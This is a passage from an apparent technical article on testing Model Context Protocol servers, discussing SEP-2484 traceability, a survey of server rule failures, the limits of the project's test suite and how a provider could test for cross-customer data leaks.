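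These totals cover only the suite and don't show whether any SDK passes. They are still more useful than a pass rate alone, because readers can review the reasons for the 60 exclusions and disagree with some of them.

Older rules have no such record because SEP-2484 isn't retroactive. A requirement that became final before SEP-2484 took effect can remain untested indefinitely unless somebody volunteers a test.

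### Arcade's survey of 41,924 servers

Many servers were breaking those older rules. *Rules Are Not Suggestions* (Dreyer, 2026), presented at an MCP conference in April 2026, analyzed 41,924 MCP servers and found that 94% failed at least one check and 85% failed two or more. Dreyer works for Arcade, which sells MCP software for server hosting, authorization and evaluation. Arcade built the two tools used for the checks, and it stands to gain if companies believe most servers are faulty.

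| Requirement | Servers that failed |
|---|---|
| Check the Origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request | Over 80% |
| Publish the metadata document that names the authorization server | 67% |
| Tell the client how to log in, using the WWW-Authenticate header | 24% |
| Reply with code 401 when a login is required | 22% |

The 94% includes faults in how servers describe their tools, which affected 43,251 of the 218,410 tools Arcade inspected, so it is not a rate of security failures. MCP also had four versions within about a year. By Dreyer's own timeline, the Origin check became mandatory only in November 2025, so a server finished that summer could fail a rule that didn't exist yet.

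Dreyer's 22% figure combines two different failures. A server that should reply 401 might instead let the caller in, which is dangerous, or refuse with a 403, which keeps the caller out but doesn't prompt the client to log in. The slides also don't give the number of servers behind each percentage, which matters because the Model Context Protocol specification makes authorization optional, and a server that is open to everyone doesn't need to send a 401. A follow-up test should send a request without a token, record the status code and check whether any data came back.

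Dreyer complained that the project's own suite couldn't have caught these failures. Its authorization tests covered only clients, and it had no tests of the metadata document or the Origin header. Dreyer asked for server tests and for a test of every requirement. SEP-2484 partly meets the second request, but only for new changes.

Progress on server tests was slow. In May, Carleton excluded two requirements on authorization servers because the suite could only read the servers' metadata, not take them through a login. In June, mcpkit's copy of the traceability rows still listed the lack of tests for servers that require a login as one reason for excluding another requirement. Meanwhile, mcpkit's developers had tested it with a separate server authorization suite, kept in their own copy of the repository, and it passed.

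Hosted testing, promised in the programme for Carleton's September talk, would let developers test the clients and servers they actually run. That would be an improvement because an SDK's score comes from a small demonstration program built with the SDK, and a company can add faulty code of its own to a library that passes every test.

### Leaks from a server that follows every rule

Even a hosted test of the provider's server would miss the fault that matters most to Firm B. Suppose Firm A's agent logs in properly and requests Firm B's invoice B-2207, and the server returns it in a reply with every field that MCP requires. The server has followed the protocol but disclosed one customer's invoice to another. The Asana exposure could have looked like this from the outside.

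MCP says servers must control access to each of the things they offer, but the traceability file excludes that rule as "not testable via protocol messages". A general test suite can't test it in practice, because the suite lacks information about who owns which record. The provider has that information and can test the rule, since a forbidden request for another user's record and a response that leaks it are both ordinary protocol messages.

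Two other excluded rules also cover failures that the provider can test. One forbids caches shared between different logins. The other applies when a tool needs an answer from the user, such as a confirmation. The server may then give the client saved state to return with the answer. The suite checks that a server rejects altered state, but it doesn't test reuse, because only some servers, such as payment servers, need the state to work only once, and the suite can't identify them.

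The provider already has tests for reads of B-2207 and for cached answers, but it should also run the cache test with both firms' clerks using the same client. To test saved state, the tester confirms a payment for A-1072, then sends the same state and confirmation again. The test bank should record only one transfer.

The provider can also keep a traceability file for its own contracts. The sentence "the agent must respect customer boundaries" would need a row for every way to reach a record, from direct lookup to background jobs. A promise that the provider's staff won't discuss one customer's suppliers with another would get an exclusion, because no software can observe the conversation.
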